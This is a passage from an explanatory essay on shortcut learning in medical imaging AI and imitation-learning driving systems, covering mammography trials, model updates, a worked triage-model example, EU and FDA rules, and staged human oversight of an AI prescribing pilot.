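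*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated another product, Google's mammography system, in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, the system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and cleared slightly fewer healthy women. When the researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they needed to reset the score above which it flags a mammogram. A good result on stored images can therefore depend on a setting that is wrong for later patients, though the shift doesn't prove that the system used a shortcut.

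Software also changes. MASAI used Transpara version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared that version with the newer 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version was better on average, giving its top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%.

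But 11 of those 737 cancers lost their top score. Ten of the 11 were invasive, and six of those ten were of the highest grade, compared with about a quarter of all invasive cancers with a known grade. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained a top score and 24 lost one. These numbers are small and aren't evidence of a shortcut, but they show that an update can improve average performance while changing which women's cancers the software would miss. All the images came from one model of scanner at two centres, so the comparison can't show how either version handles other equipment.

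England is now running a larger trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening, with nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) at 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It should provide much more evidence than MASAI about variation between sites.

### Cars that copy the driver

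Shortcut learning can also affect networks that learn to drive by imitation. These networks are trained on recordings of human driving to predict the driver's next action from the car's sensor data. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake when it is on. This works almost perfectly on recorded drives, but on the road the light comes on only after braking, so the network never starts to brake. If the dashboard were covered, the network would have to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

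The driver's previous action can play the same role as the light, because people who are braking now were usually braking a moment ago. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several simulated control tasks and Atari games, and the resulting policies performed worse.

To repair this, they trained a single network to act on any subset of the input variables. If $x$ is the list of variables and $g$ is a list of ones and zeros that keeps or hides each of them, the network computes

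$$\text{action} = \pi(g \odot x,\; g)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. They then searched for the best $g$, either by letting the policy act and measuring its reward or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. The recordings alone could not have settled it, since braking for the light and braking for the pedestrian fit them equally well.

Later work found the same thing in more realistic driving. Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, described an "inertia problem" in a driving simulator. In the training data, stopped cars mostly stay stopped, so a network can learn that low speed means no acceleration, and then never pull away. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, found that leading simulator models got back into lane by steering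 towards the next point on their route. This helps when the points are close together but makes the car cut corners when they are far apart.

The usual tests on recorded drives could miss this. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhiqi Li and colleagues (2024) gave a simple network no camera images and little more than the car's own motion. It predicted the human driver's path about as well as leading camera-based systems on nuScenes, a popular dataset in which roughly three-quarters of the driving is straight ahead. A system can therefore score well on this test while barely using its cameras.

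These results come from simulators and research datasets, so they don't show how often commercial driving systems have the fault. Developers have known about it for years, though. At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) hid the car's past motion in half of their training examples for *ChauffeurNet* to stop the network from simply continuing that motion.

### What each kind of assurance covers

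| Assurance | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same-distribution accuracy | How often the model is right on data like its training data | Any shortcut that works on both |
| Worst-group accuracy | Whether the model fails when a known cue misleads | Cues nobody recorded, and failures in groups too small to measure |
| External validation | How well the model works at one more institution | Cues that are the same everywhere, and the reason for any drop |
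| Explanations | Candidate cues, including unsuspected ones | Cues spread over the whole image, and how much a cue affects errors |
| Randomised trial | What using the model does to outcomes under the trial's conditions | Other sites, other versions, and rare kinds of patient |
| Monitoring after release | Changes as patients, equipment or software change | Errors that nobody discovers, and all harm before the alarm |

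Explanation methods have improved since the first heatmap audits, but an expert still has to judge which features are suspicious. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) combine several methods to find such features in medical networks, label the affected images and retrain the networks. They report success on four medical datasets, including skin photographs and heart recordings. They also warn that some suspicious features, such as slight colour shifts between scanners, have no specific location to highlight. Others overlap with real signs of disease.

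Unlike everything above them in the table, trials measure what happens to patients without anyone having to guess which cue a model uses. They are also slow. MASAI enrolled its first participants in 2021 and reported its main outcome in 2026, after the maker had released a newer version of the system.

### A hospital choosing a triage model

Suppose a hospital's emergency department wants software that moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the front of the queue. It is choosing between two programs with the same false alarm rate. In the makers' test data, 80% of the collapsed-lung cases have a chest drain, the same share as in the NIH collection. The other numbers in this example are invented.

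| Share of collapsed lungs found | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a drain | 95% | 85% |
| Patients without a drain | 60% | 85% |
| Makers' test data (80% with a drain) | 88% | 85% |
| This emergency department (none with a drain) | 60% | 85% |

The hospital should buy Model A if it goes by the makers' figures. External validation would support the same wrong choice if the second hospital's archive had the same share of drains. Worst-group accuracy would reverse the ranking, but only if somebody had labelled the drains. A heatmap might prompt somebody to label them.

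The hospital can also run both models on its own emergency patients while radiologists read every image as usual, without seeing the models' results. It can do this without knowing whether either model relies on chest drains. Among 50 patients with collapsed lungs, Model A would find about 30 cases and Model B about 42 or 43, a gap that chance would rarely produce. If the department sees 100 such patients a year, collecting 50 cases would take about six months.

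Testing on 50 cases can distinguish a bad model from a decent one, but it can't show that a model is nearly perfect. If a model misses none of $n$ cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), which is 6% for 50 cases.

The harm from a missed finding depends on whether and how soon a radiologist reads the X-rays that the software doesn't flag. A patient with a missed collapsed lung waits longer if a radiologist reads them all later the same day, but may go home with the condition if nobody does. Some proposals for screening would leave unflagged images unread. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The researchers could calculate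 the 2.7% figure only because radiologists had read every examination.

Misses become hard to count once people stop reading the unflagged images. Suppose the emergency department takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year, uses Model A, and has staff re-read a random 5% of those it doesn't flag. The model misses 40 collapsed lungs, and the staff catch two of them on average. In about one year in eight, they would catch none. Some of the missed patients would come back, but others would go elsewhere, so the hospital's records could show few misses even if Model A was missing four cases in ten.

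### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Articles 10 and 15, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), do not mention shortcuts or confounding.

Article 10 requires training and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and to take account of the setting in which people will use the system. Developers must also look for biases likely to affect health and safety. The requirement about setting could cover the drains, since an emergency department is a different setting from a ward. Requiring representative data would not be enough, because a representative sample of treated patients would include many with drains.

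Article 15 requires a system to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to be resilient to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The maker must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. The article doesn't require a test in which the link between a cue and the label is broken, so a maker could honestly declare Model A's 88% accuracy without running one.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and to 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws in Annex I. Mondaq places AI medical devices under the later date. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply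 by 2 August 2030.

Technical standards could specify what "appropriate" means, but only one, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The medical timetable may change again, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend both the medical device rules and the Act's Annex I.

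In the United States, the clearest mention of the problem is in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, ten principles that the FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. They list "potential confounding factors" among the things to consider when testing a device, but they are not binding. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which is also not binding, gives more detailed advice on what makers should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime.

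The FDA has addressed updates more concretely. Under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker can get advance approval for specified changes and for how it will test them. Whether this testing would catch an update that improves average performance but misses more high-grade cancers depends on which tests the plan includes. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that more guidance may follow.

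In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two scales for judging risk, which are how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do.

### Loosening oversight in stages

A pilot in Utah scores high on the first of those scales and low on the second. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the state is letting an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

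No public evidence suggests that this system relies on a shortcut, but a hypothetical example shows what the stages could catch. Suppose that a group makes up 5% of patients, and that the system picks the wrong treatment for one in five of them because it learned from few pictures of skin like theirs. The first 100 patients would include about five from this group, and the chance that all five get the right treatment is $0.8^5$, or 33%. Among 500 patients there would be about 25, and the chance that all of them get the right treatment falls below 1%.

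So the first stage could easily miss such a fault, but the second would probably catch it if the reviewers can recognise a wrong choice. A fault affecting a group ten times rarer could escape both stages. Neither stage can detect problems introduced later, such as by a software update after the 500th patient, so only the weekly sample could catch those.

### Whether measured outcomes are enough

One view is that a network should not be left unsupervised where errors could do serious harm if it has known shortcuts, or even might have unknown ones. A shortcut can go unnoticed until it fails, so a model that relies on one can, with luck, build up as good a record as a sound model. Pahde and colleagues write of "potentially fatal consequences". Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models simple enough to read directly.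 A person could then at least spot a rule about drains before anyone relied on the model. This is hard to achieve for images, because even a readable rule has to start from features that a network extracted.

The opposing view is that outcomes are what matter. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors have long used treatments nobody understood because trials showed that they helped. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021), similarly recommends thorough validation over explanations of single decisions. Oakden-Rayner is the radiologist who found the chest-drain shortcut, so he recommends this knowing that shortcuts can do harm. Relying on human readers is also risky. In MASAI, pairs of radiologists working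 without AI missed about a quarter of the cancers.

The comparison with drugs supports relying on measured outcomes only up to a point, because evidence about a network's outcomes goes out of date sooner. A network's results can change with updates to its software or to equipment such as scanners, while a pill stays the same from year to year and its effects don't depend on the scanner.

Requiring proof that a network uses no shortcuts would rule out every network, and the same standard would rule out most doctors. A more reasonable standard would require good outcomes in the patients and conditions where the network will be used, including cases where a cue it might plausibly rely on fails, and a way to detect when it starts to miss people. Detecting misses is the harder requirement to meet when the network is used unsupervised. A patient whose acne cream doesn't work will probably complain,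 but a cancer that nobody looked for may take two years to appear.
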